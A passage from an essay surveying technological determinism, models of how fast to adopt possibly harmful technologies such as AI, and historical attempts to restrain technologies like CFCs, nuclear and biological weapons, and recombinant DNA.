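Edgerton's evidence is strong against the claim that new technology always replaces old, but weaker against Ellul, who said that people choose the most efficient method, not the newest. German generals would probably have replaced many of their horses with lorries if they had had the fuel, and supersonic flights cost too much. Edgerton shows that a technology's importance depends on circumstances, but some of those circumstances, such as fuel supply and cost, help determine which method is most efficient, and Ellul thought people chose on that basis.

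### Engineers as agents of mutation

In *Are We Losing Control?*, the computer engineer Edward Lee describes software development as an evolutionary process. For most of his 40-year career, he believed that the software he wrote was the result of his own decisions. He now calls this belief "digital creationism" and argues that a programmer's tools, programming languages and existing code determine much of the result. In his comparison, engineers produce mutations, and society selects among them as users decide which software spreads.

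Lee borrows an example from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about fishing boats in Brittany. Builders copy only the boats that come back, so it is "the sea herself who fashions the boats". Lee suggests that teenagers may similarly have shaped Facebook more than its engineers did.

Lee's account resembles Samuel Butler's joke about evolving machines. Ellul thought the most efficient method wins, but Lee thinks the one that spreads best does. Lee's view fits social media better, because an app can spread well while wasting its users' time.

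Lee says people are not losing control of technology, because "we never had control". He thinks governments can only nudge the process, and that outlawing particular technologies will not work. The history of leaded petrol counts against this, since governments did eventually outlaw it and cars stopped using it. So does the steamboat law of 1852, which kept boats with weak boilers from carrying passengers. Congress thus did some of the selecting that Alain attributed to the sea.

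Lee is more persuasive about where governments should act. If users and engineers keep changing each other, a law that affects only companies may achieve little. He points out that people click "accept" on privacy notices that tell them how a company will use their data. But his account spreads responsibility very widely, which Leo Marx would probably have disliked. Facebook's users had less influence than the executives who chose how it would make money.

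### AI as an unstoppable force

The historian G. Pascal Zachary argues in *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) that politicians often talk about AI as though it came from outside society. His main example is Senator Bernie Sanders, who said in an October 2025 video that everybody agreed AI and robotics would transform the world, and that people disagreed only about how and who would benefit. Most scholars of technology, by contrast, think society shapes technology at every stage.

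Zachary is a little hard on Sanders. Sanders named the billionaires he expected to profit and proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay, which suggests he didn't think AI was beyond all control. Zachary's stronger point is that Sanders and others discuss how people should adapt to AI, or what "guardrails" to put around it, but say much less about what kind of AI anyone should build.

The belief that nobody can stop a technology can be partly self-fulfilling. A company that expects AI to arrive regardless of what it does has little reason to wait, and if every company thinks this way, AI will arrive sooner. This resembles Collingridge's hedging circle, in which planners built power stations to meet demand that their own forecasts had encouraged. An observer could not tell from the result alone whether the technology was unstoppable or too few people had tried to stop it.

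Zachary nevertheless wants scholars to take determinism more seriously. He quotes a later essay in which Winner accepted that constructivist ideas were useful for reconstructing past choices but called them "distinctly impotent" for decisions people face now. Winner's judgment seems too harsh. Knowing that women and older men changed the bicycle gives people today a reason to ask who is missing from decisions about AI, although it does not tell them how to include those who are.

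### Evidence that could separate the views

Determinists and constructivists can each explain almost any single invention afterward. Their predictions differ more clearly when different people face the same technical possibilities.

| | If technology follows its own logic | If people settle its course |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors working separately | They often reach the same invention at about the same time | They often reach different inventions, or none |
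| Countries with the same knowledge | They end up with similar systems | They keep different systems |
| Societies that refuse a technology | They soon give in or fall behind | They can refuse for generations |

Simultaneous invention is the best evidence for determinism. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US Patent Office on 14 February 1876. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In 1939 physicists independently thought of a nuclear chain reaction within days of one another.

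Suppose five laboratories each have a 30 per cent chance of making the same discovery within five years. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If one laboratory gives up, the probability falls only to 76 per cent. An individual inventor can therefore do little to prevent a discovery that many others are close to making.

Simultaneous invention is evidence about maker control, not social control. Even if two people invent the telephone on the same day, others can still choose not to install one. Lists of simultaneous inventions also omit ideas that only one person ever had and workable ideas that nobody pursued.

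Comparing countries and cities gives a more mixed result. Thomas Hughes compared Samuel Insull's system in Chicago with electricity supply in Berlin and London before the First World War. Engineers in the three cities had much the same technical knowledge, but Chicago and Berlin relied on a few large power stations, while local governments in London protected their own small suppliers. Greater London had 65 electricity companies and public suppliers, with 70 power stations operating at ten different frequencies.

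London's politics had produced a very different system, and Londoners were able to keep it for decades, though it made their electricity expensive. Parliament eventually decided to replace this patchwork. It created a national electricity board in 1926, and the new grid brought a common frequency and larger stations.

Countries have converged less on how to generate electricity. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while Germany closed its last ones in April 2023. Both countries have skilled engineers and access to the same reactor designs, and neither has considered doing without electricity. Countries seem to have much more freedom in how they meet a need than in whether they have it, roughly as Winner's technological imperative would predict.

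Refused technologies are the hardest evidence for a determinist to explain, but only if the society could have built the technology and would have benefited from it. The refusal also has to last under competition. If the society adopts the technology after all as soon as a neighbour gains an advantage, Ellul could cite the case as support for his own view.

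## How fast to adopt when harm may be permanent

A society that can refuse a technology can also adopt it slowly. It loses some of the benefits by waiting, but hurrying may cause permanent harm. In the 1970s the philosopher Hans Jonas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave nearly opposite advice about this choice. Economists have since built models to calculate how long to wait, and the results depend heavily on how people find out about the harm.

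### Jonas on the worse forecast

In *Technology and Responsibility*, Jonas (1972) argued that older ethics dealt with people who lived near one another and saw the results of their actions quickly. The effects of modern technology reach distant places and future generations, accumulate, and are often irreversible. Each new step therefore takes place in conditions that nobody has experienced. He concluded that people's power to act had outgrown their power to foresee, and that "ignorance of the ultimate implications becomes itself a reason for responsible restraint".

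Jonas turned this into a rule in his book *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). When forecasts conflict, people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss" (quoted in Dinneen 2014, *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*). He based the rule on a ban on ever gambling with the existence or the essence of humanity. Because the ban protects humanity's essence, it covers not only extinction but also, for example, genetic changes that might distort what people are.

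The rule corrects for an imbalance, because governments answer to people who are alive now and not to the future people who would suffer most from a permanent harm. A society can also usually take up a forgone benefit later, but it cannot recover from extinction.

Jonas's rule resembles the precautionary principle in law, which lets officials act against a risk before scientists are certain of it. But legal precautions are provisional, according to Bertrand Guillaume (2019) in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, and officials adjust them as the evidence improves. Jonas, he writes, thought the uncertainty would never go away, so he made the duty absolute and let the mere possibility of the worst outcome trigger it.

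People can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any choice, including the choice to refuse a technology. Someone who fears reactor accidents will oppose nuclear power, and someone who fears a ruined climate may want more of it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives a projection of about 4,000 cancer deaths from Chernobyl and an estimate that respiratory illness from American coal power killed 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Jonas could reply that his rule does not apply here, because neither reactor accidents nor coal pollution threatens humanity as a whole. But people would still have to decide which technologies do, and it is hard to decide that without asking how likely each catastrophe is.

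Favouring alarming forecasts also makes it hard to identify bad forecasters. *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes Jonas's defence that people prophesy doom to avert it, so mocking them when things turn out well would be unjust. He is right about warnings that people acted on, but if the defence covers every warning, no outcome can count against a forecaster.

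Jonas even wondered whether enough restraint might require a benign tyranny or a lie told for the public good. Dinneen argues, plausibly, that Jonas meant these suggestions as warnings, to get people to change while they still had a choice. A government that took the suggestions literally would find it harder to convince people of real dangers.

### Wildavsky's defence of trial and error

Four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky (1979) wrote *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* in which he stood by his article's claim that "no risk is the highest risk of all". He objected to the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against mistakes. "Without error there is no learning," he wrote, adding that the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

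In his account, the first models of anything are unreliable, and people find the faults by using them, so later models are safer. A society that stops at the first models never gets the safer ones. Proving that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because someone has to rule out one possibility after another. Small firms cannot afford this, so a few large organisations take over, and their mistakes affect everybody.

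Wildavsky wanted societies to rely more on resilience, the ability to recover from unexpected trouble. He thought resilience required variety, so he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry. Collingridge wanted societies to keep several technologies available for much the same reason.

Forbidding trials can also harm people. If a country pays extra for energy to avoid a risk, poor people suffer most, in their health as well as their income. Contemporary Thinkers, a website about political writers, describes another of his examples, in which a government bans a slightly toxic chemical that has long been in use and manufacturers replace it with a little-known one. Suppose the old chemical kills 10 people a year, while the new one has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of killing 500 a year. The ban will probably save lives, but it raises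 the expected number of deaths from 10 to 50 a year.

The history of steamboats supports Wildavsky quite well, since they became much safer before Congress passed an effective law. But his phrase "pioneers pay the costs" makes the arrangement sound fairer than it was, because the people who died were mostly passengers and crew who had no say in the boilers' design.

Leaded petrol is a much harder case for his argument. A boiler explosion kills people on one boat, and everyone knows at once that something went wrong. Lead harmed children across whole countries for decades without symptoms that a parent would notice. Trial and error works when people notice mistakes early, while they are still small enough to survive, and when someone has the power to act on them. It therefore depends on the technology being corrigible in something like Collingridge's sense.

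Wildavsky knew that his approach had limits. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that people would need to anticipate the difficulties "from which we could not recover" if the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause catastrophe. In his later book *Searching for Safety*, he accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better.

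So Wildavsky and Jonas disagreed mainly about how common such cases are. Jonas thought modern technology had made them normal, while Wildavsky thought they were exceptions. Neither rule helps much with a technology that has, say, a one in ten chance of doing permanent harm. A ban seems excessive at those odds, but adopting the technology everywhere to find out whether it does harm seems too dangerous.

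### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) calculate when each sector of an economy should adopt a promising but possibly harmful technology. In their model, each sector, such as banking or education, uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have seriously harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. They give the example of schools that cannot get rid of language models even after finding that pupils learn less with them.

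In the model, a sector should use the new technology when

aQn − Qo > mLh × [Qo/(r − go) + (d − a)Qn/(r − gn)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- Qn and Qo are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and gn and go are the rates at which they grow each year.
- a is the new technology's advantage in this sector, so the sector produces aQn with the new technology and Qo with the old one.
- d is the damage, so a sector using the new technology after a disaster does dQn of harm a year.
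- m is the current belief that a disaster will ever come, and L is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is going to.
- h is the chance that the sector cannot switch back.
- r is the discount rate, which determines how much less people value a benefit or loss for each year they have to wait for it.

The left side is the sector's current gain per year. The right side is its expected loss from risking a trap. A yearly amount that starts at Q and grows at rate g forever is worth Q/(r − g) today. A trapped sector's loss is the old technology's output forever, plus the damage, minus whatever the new technology still produces. Multiplying m, L and h gives the chance of falling into the trap in any one year.

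Suppose a = 1, d = 2, Qn = 1.5, Qo = 1, r = 0.05, go = 0.01, m = 0.1, L = 0.05 and h = 0.5. The gain is then 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the chance of a trap is 0.0025, or one in 400, a year. The table compares two growth rates for the new technology.

| Growth of the new technology (gn) | Value of the lost old output | Value of the net damage | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 25 | 75 | 0.25 | Adopt |
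| 0.045 | 25 | 300 | 0.81 | Wait |

The wait can be short. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so m falls. In the second case, m drops from 10 to about 8 per cent in just under five years. Both technologies also improve over that time, and the gain then exceeds the expected loss.

### Why faster growth can justify slower adoption

In this model, rapid improvement can be a reason to hold a technology back, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it. Raising the growth rate gn from 3 to 4.5 per cent quadruples the value of the possible damage, from 75 to 300.

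Faster growth makes the trap much worse but barely changes the loss from a short delay. With 3 per cent growth, waiting five years gives up about 10 per cent of everything the new technology will ever produce. With 4.5 per cent growth, it gives up about 2.5 per cent of a total that is four times larger. The loss is about 7 in both cases, before counting what the old technology produces in the meantime.

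However, faster growth also raises the gain from adopting a new technology, because the technology pulls further ahead of the old one each year. Acemoglu and Lensman show that this effect can dominate early on, but that after some point faster growth always means less adoption.

Their own example covers a whole economy in which damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, the discount rate is 4 per cent, and half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back. They start with a 20 per cent chance of disaster, which is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also include lesser misuses. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive.

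On the best path, full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8 per cent. The least dangerous sectors adopt first, and adoption speeds up as people become confident. With these numbers, people's estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

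The surprising result holds only if the damage would be large. If the harm from a disaster would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth should speed up adoption. When the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large justifies a longer wait, even if people expect the damage to be small.

The result also depends on the harm lasting forever. With 4.5 per cent growth, about 60 per cent of the value of the damage comes from harm more than a century away. If trapped sectors could escape after 50 years, the expected loss in the example would fall from 0.81 to about 0.22, and the sector should adopt at once. A society would therefore need to consider how long a trap would last as well as how likely it is.

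Other reasons for slowing down can reverse the effect of growth on the best speed of adoption. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares gradual with instant adoption when a society can absorb only a limited amount of change at a time. Suppose adopting slowly avoids adjustment costs of 6 but gives up benefits of 4 for every percentage point the technology adds to growth. Slow adoption is then better only if the technology adds less than 1.5 points. Faster growth is a reason to hurry here because the adjustment costs depend on the speed of change, not on how much growth the technology adds.

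### What people can learn by waiting

The most doubtful assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is that society discovers harm at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is sometimes true, since scientists warned about lead in petrol before most drivers had used it. But researchers could not have measured the effect on children's IQ until children had breathed the exhaust.

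Waiting helps much less if people can learn about the danger only by using the technology. In the worked example with 4.5 per cent growth, m would stay at 10 per cent while nobody used the technology, because nobody would be learning about the danger. Under the same rule, people would then wait about ten years instead of five, until the technology had improved enough to be worth the risk.

The economist Joshua Gans (2024) examines this case in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. He uses a simpler two-period model, in which the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. Suppose that in each period full use brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The chance that it is harmful is 35 per cent, so full use loses 0.05 per period on average, and nobody would adopt it if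 there were nothing to learn. The next table shows what each choice is worth over both periods when benefits in the second count for 10 per cent less.

| Use in the first period | If people can stop later | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Full | 0.54 | −0.10 |

Full use is best when people can stop later, because they learn for certain whether the technology is harmful and drop it if it is. If they cannot stop, a trial at about half scale is best, because it gives them a fair chance of discovering any harm while limiting how much of it they are stuck with.

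Gans finds that when people can reverse the adoption of a technology, the chance to learn from using it favours faster adoption. When they can't, the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious, because they would otherwise have adopted at full scale. It can also lead pessimists to try a technology they would otherwise have refused. If people can learn just as well in a laboratory, they never need to adopt early to learn.

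This supports Wildavsky, but only if use reveals harm. In Gans's model, full use in the first period always reveals any harm by the second. With leaded petrol, widespread use hid the harm by leaving few unexposed people to compare with. A trial is more informative if some people stay out of it and someone independent collects the results. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) recommends small experiments with AI, instead of a pause in development, to find harms while people can still limit the damage.

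Laboratory findings can go out of date, since the technology may change before anyone uses them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this for AI safety research. If each unit of progress in AI makes half of what researchers know obsolete, only a quarter is still useful after two units. Stronger models may also make safety research more productive. Both are reasons to pause AI development later, but a later pause leaves people unprotected against the dangers that come first. If knowledge keeps its value and research does not get more productive, the best time to pause is at the start.

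Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that early use might teach people about misuse, which could justify experiments in a few sectors, but that it might also increase the risk. Faster adoption could be best, they add, if regulation can prevent misuse. They assume that society cares only about average outcomes, although many people would accept a worse average to avoid the worst outcomes. They also stress that nobody knows the right values for most of the parameters in their model, so their figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts.

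### Taxes and sector bans

Private firms would not follow even a perfect rule for society, because they usually bear only part of the damage. Suppose a firm in the earlier example would suffer damage of 1, while society as a whole would suffer 2. At 4.5 per cent growth, the firm's own expected loss is only about 0.06, so it adopts to gain 0.5, although society would be better off waiting.

Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax on using the new technology that would correct this. It equals the expected damage that the firm ignores:

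tax = mLh × (d − c)Qn/(r − gn)

where c is the firm's private damage. In the example it comes to 0.75, which raises the firm's total expected cost to 0.81, the same as society's. At 3 per cent growth the tax would be about 0.19, and the firm would rightly adopt. The tax rises as the technology gets more powerful and falls as people grow more confident that no disaster is coming. It eventually falls to zero only if L is greater than gn.

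A government would need to know a great deal about each sector to set such taxes. A single tax for all sectors is easier to set, but it cannot change the order in which they adopt the technology. Firms that would suffer least from the harm still adopt it first, even if they would harm others most. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media companies, which could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy.

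For this problem they propose a "regulatory sandbox", which bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date and lets the others choose freely. In their model, some ban of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone, and combining one with a tax is better still. The government has to know which sectors are most dangerous, but not the exact damage in each one. They note that the European Union's plan for its AI Act already proposed to treat high-risk uses differently. If officials rank the sectors wrongly, the ban could hold back a useful sector and leave a harmful one free.

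### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns both by waiting and by expanding its technology, but cannot reverse an expansion. They recommend that the regulator cap how much the firm can expand in each period and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a regulator might let a company supply its system to 1 per cent of hospitals this year, and to 5 per cent next year if no serious fault has appeared.

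The cap works even though the firm may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. If the firm expands as far as the cap allows, society gets the pace the regulator would have chosen. If the firm goes more slowly, it probably sees a danger ahead, and a danger that worries a firm that usually cares too little about harm is good reason for caution, so society benefits too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives a better guarantee in the worst case. Under slightly stricter assumptions, the cap is also the only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

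They are less sure that AI needs such a limit yet. They think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems now looks premature, because later systems have done no significant harm and people have learned a lot from them. That is fair evidence against harms that appear quickly, but much weaker evidence against an unlikely, permanent catastrophe. The decades without an accidental nuclear explosion are weak evidence in the same way.

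The speed limit comes closer than the other rules to giving both Jonas and Wildavsky what they wanted, since it allows trials but keeps each one small. The regulator must still judge how large the next step can safely be. The proof involves only one firm and one regulator, so it does not cover a rival in a country with no speed limit.

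## Where control has been kept

Advice about how fast to adopt a technology is useful only if people can hold it back. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, thinks they have almost never managed to. *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and perhaps close down a technology. It describes a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use, and then spreads.

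In *Containment for AI*, Suleyman (2024) accepts nuclear weapons as, at best, "a very partial and uneasy exception" to the pattern of technologies spreading widely, because thousands of warheads remain and there have been many close calls. His examples of the pattern are the printing press and the internal combustion engine. Europe had one of Gutenberg's presses in the 1440s and about 1,000 presses fifty years later. Carl Benz had sold only 69 cars eight years after inventing his, but a century or so later there were over two billion internal combustion engines.

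His evidence suffers from selection bias. The book lists 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, according to a review from Air University, but only technologies that spread can make such a list. If there had been 100 promising technologies and people had rejected 76 of them, the list would look the same.

A technology can also spread without escaping control, even on Suleyman and Bhaskar's definition. Cars are everywhere, but governments license drivers and took the lead out of petrol. The book's argument is much stronger when the aim is to stop a cheap technology that many people want from spreading. Suleyman still thinks containment "must be possible", and the book ends with ten steps towards it.

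### Technologies that people turned down

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has looked for the cases that such lists leave out. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) reports that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas lists about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more study.

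Maas thinks people underestimate how often technologies have been restrained because they remember weapons that armies used better than technologies that were never built. People also tend to assume that an abandoned project would never have worked.

Sometimes that assumption is right, and some of Maas's cases involve no restraint. English investors avoided mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

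The difference can greatly change the measured success rate. Suppose 35 countries consider building a weapon and 10 build it. Of the other 25, suppose 12 could not have built it and 8 had no use for it. That leaves 15 countries with both the means and the motive, of which 5, or 33 per cent, held back. Counting all 25 as having held back would give 71 per cent.

Human cloning shows how lack of demand can look like restraint. Most countries condemned or banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, thinks the bans held only because so few people wanted cloning. Blinding laser weapons are a better example of restraint. Countries agreed to ban them in 1995, when the Red Cross thought their production was imminent, although armies may not have wanted them much either.

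AI Impacts, a research group, uses a stricter test. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could expect to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, discusses three cases that the group investigated:

- Geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most of the research.
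- Nuclear power, which some countries banned and others made very expensive through regulation.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Nobody ran one for Covid-19 until after regulators had approved several vaccines, although earlier trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month.

Korzekwa's main doubt is about who could have collected the gains. A cooler planet would benefit billions of people, but no company could charge them for it. The incentive may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion, which would make the restraint less impressive.

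Successful restraint can also be a mistake. Korzekwa thinks current nuclear safety rules are far too strict, and AI Impacts estimates that limits on nuclear power cause thousands of deaths a year. People blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful, so regulators have an incentive to be too cautious.

Restraint can depend on very few people. Scientists largely avoided geoengineering research until 2006, when the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers grew more than twentyfold within two years.

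### Four attempts at control

Sandberg compared many bans and found that they tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority can impose the ban and enforce it. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor. None of the bans he studied was completely effective.

The table compares four well-known attempts.

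| | Who could act | Substitutes | Could others see cheating? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar conference, 1975 | A few hundred scientists and their funders | Weakened bacteria for risky experiments | Partly, through colleagues and published work | Research resumed under rules that funders later relaxed |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Governments and a few chemical companies | Other coolants and spray gases | Yes, by measuring the air | Countries almost stopped making the worst chemicals |
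| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Governments, above all the superpowers | Protection by a nuclear ally | Often, but not always | Nine nuclear states today |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Governments | Other weapons | Rarely | Most members seem to comply, but the Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |

**Asilomar.** In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that a common gut bacterium carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The riskier experiments required secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

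The US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into rules in 1976 and could enforce them by withholding grants. A San Francisco laboratory racing to copy the insulin gene broke the rules in 1977, and the breach became public within months. Recombinant DNA research caused no serious outbreak, and the Institutes began to relax the rules a few years later because the danger looked smaller than people had feared. The conference is good evidence that scientists can pause their own work for a few months without losing much, but it does not show that the pause prevented a disaster.

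**The Montreal Protocol.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which Midgley had developed as safe refrigerants, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half, and later agreements required a full phase-out. Every country eventually joined. Members limited trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

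CFCs were brought under control even though they seemed to be a textbook case of Collingridge's dilemma, since their harm was discovered only after refrigerators and spray cans around the world depended on them. Replacing them was possible because people wanted working refrigerators and didn't care which gas was inside. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, resisted controls for years, then supported an international limit in 1986, when it could expect to sell the replacements.

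Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) calls the Montreal Protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, though, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut those too.

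**Nuclear non-proliferation.** In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. By 1975 six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel probably had bombs as well. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and inspectors check their nuclear material. In return, the five recognised nuclear states promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. Governments could not keep the physics secret, but Sandberg points out that they could still restrict materials and key equipment. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border.

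Even so, Sandberg thinks non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for protection, to give up their weapons programmes. Pressure worked less well on governments that did not need American help. Iraq hid a weapons programme from inspectors until after its defeat in 1991. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

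Kennedy's forecast makes the treaty look a little more effective than it was. He was describing what might happen if diplomacy failed, and forecasts of the time tended to count countries that could build a bomb, including some that had little wish to. But South Korea and Taiwan did have reasons to build one. Suleyman is right that the danger remains, but keeping the number of nuclear states to nine surely counts as curtailing a technology.

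**The Biological Weapons Convention.** The United States ended its biological weapons programme in 1969, and the convention banned such weapons. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then greatly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The programme's full scale emerged only after a senior scientist defected in 1989.

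A biological weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory, and it needs neither uranium nor centrifuges. Negotiators spent years on an inspection plan, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it doubted that inspectors would catch cheats. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo on these weapons has probably slowed their spread. He may be right, but the other members' apparent compliance is weak evidence for this because cheating is hard to detect.

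Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions require a crisis. The ozone hole fits this fairly well, and so does the ban on chemical weapons, which owed much to the gas attacks of the First World War. But the scientists at Asilomar and the governments that banned blinding lasers acted on dangers that nobody had seen, so early restraint seems possible when those who accept it give up little.

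### Choosing a direction

Most of the Asilomar rules concerned accidents. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda, so the meeting hardly touched on what scientists should use recombinant DNA for. Other methods of control are meant to influence what a technology is used for as well as how safe it is.

Dutch researchers developed constructive technology assessment in the 1980s. Earlier assessments had mostly tried to forecast a technology's effects and report them to politicians. In the constructive version, designers meet future users, regulators and critics while they can still change the design. With such meetings, bicycle makers might have learned sooner that many women and older men wanted a lower bicycle.

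Responsible innovation, which became popular in the 2010s, applies similar ideas to research. In its best-known version, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten ask researchers to think ahead about consequences, include the people affected, question their own assumptions, and change course in response to what they learn. The last of these follows Collingridge's advice to keep decisions correctable.

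A British geoengineering project tested the approach in 2011. Its engineers wanted to pump water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre high, to test equipment that might one day spray particles much higher. The trial would have been almost harmless, and an ordinary safety review would probably have approved it. But the research council also asked the team to consider what the equipment was for and to consult the public, and it postponed the trial. The team cancelled it in 2012, partly because no rules governed such experiments and partly because of a dispute over a patent application. The rest of the project continued.

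Differential technology development means trying to change the order in which technologies arrive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it, conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research stops. If so, they cannot prevent a dangerous technology forever, but they can try to develop protection against it first. Sandberg notes that nothing obvious prevented people from inventing vaccines before long sea voyages began, and that doing so would have spared the Americas devastating epidemics.

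Suppose a cheap tool for making dangerous viruses will exist in ten years and a good defence in fifteen, and each unprotected year carries a 4 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe over the five-year gap is about 18 per cent. Funding the defence so that it arrives three years sooner would cut this to about 8 per cent without a ban on the tool, the same reduction as delaying the tool by three years.

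Sandberg distinguishes between technologies that make another technology safer, ones that defend against it, and ones that replace it, as the new coolants replaced CFCs. Protective technologies are often harder to identify. Research on how viruses spread, for example, helps both vaccine makers and weapon makers. In an article for Big Think, the economist Glen Weyl objects to the word "defensive" and asks "Defensive of who, from what?" A government could describe mass surveillance as defensive too.

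These methods may also affect only how a project proceeds after someone has decided to pursue it. A company that invites the public to discuss a new product has usually already decided to make it, so participants may get to choose the safeguards but not whether to go ahead. A funder whose job is to promote an industry will rarely pay for a process that might end it. The cancelled balloon trial shows that the process can stop a project, but that trial was small, had no customers, and depended on public money.

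Responsible innovation also takes time. The ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) concludes that responsible innovation frameworks "were not built for speed, secrecy, or geopolitical rivalry". OpenAI's software drafted the report, and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, reviewed and edited it. The report describes a hypothetical future in which AI makes large advances every month and laboratories hide them from rivals. Public consultation could not keep up with these advances, and people could not discuss the ones they did not know about.

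That finding comes from reasoning about a scenario, not from a study of what the frameworks achieved, but the race to build the atomic bomb supports it. The Franck Report examined the bomb's consequences carefully, but secrecy kept the public out of the discussion and the government had no obligation to change course. The ASU report recommends that governments supplement responsible innovation with enforceable measures, such as licences for the largest training runs and an international inspection agency.

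### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could then cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems.

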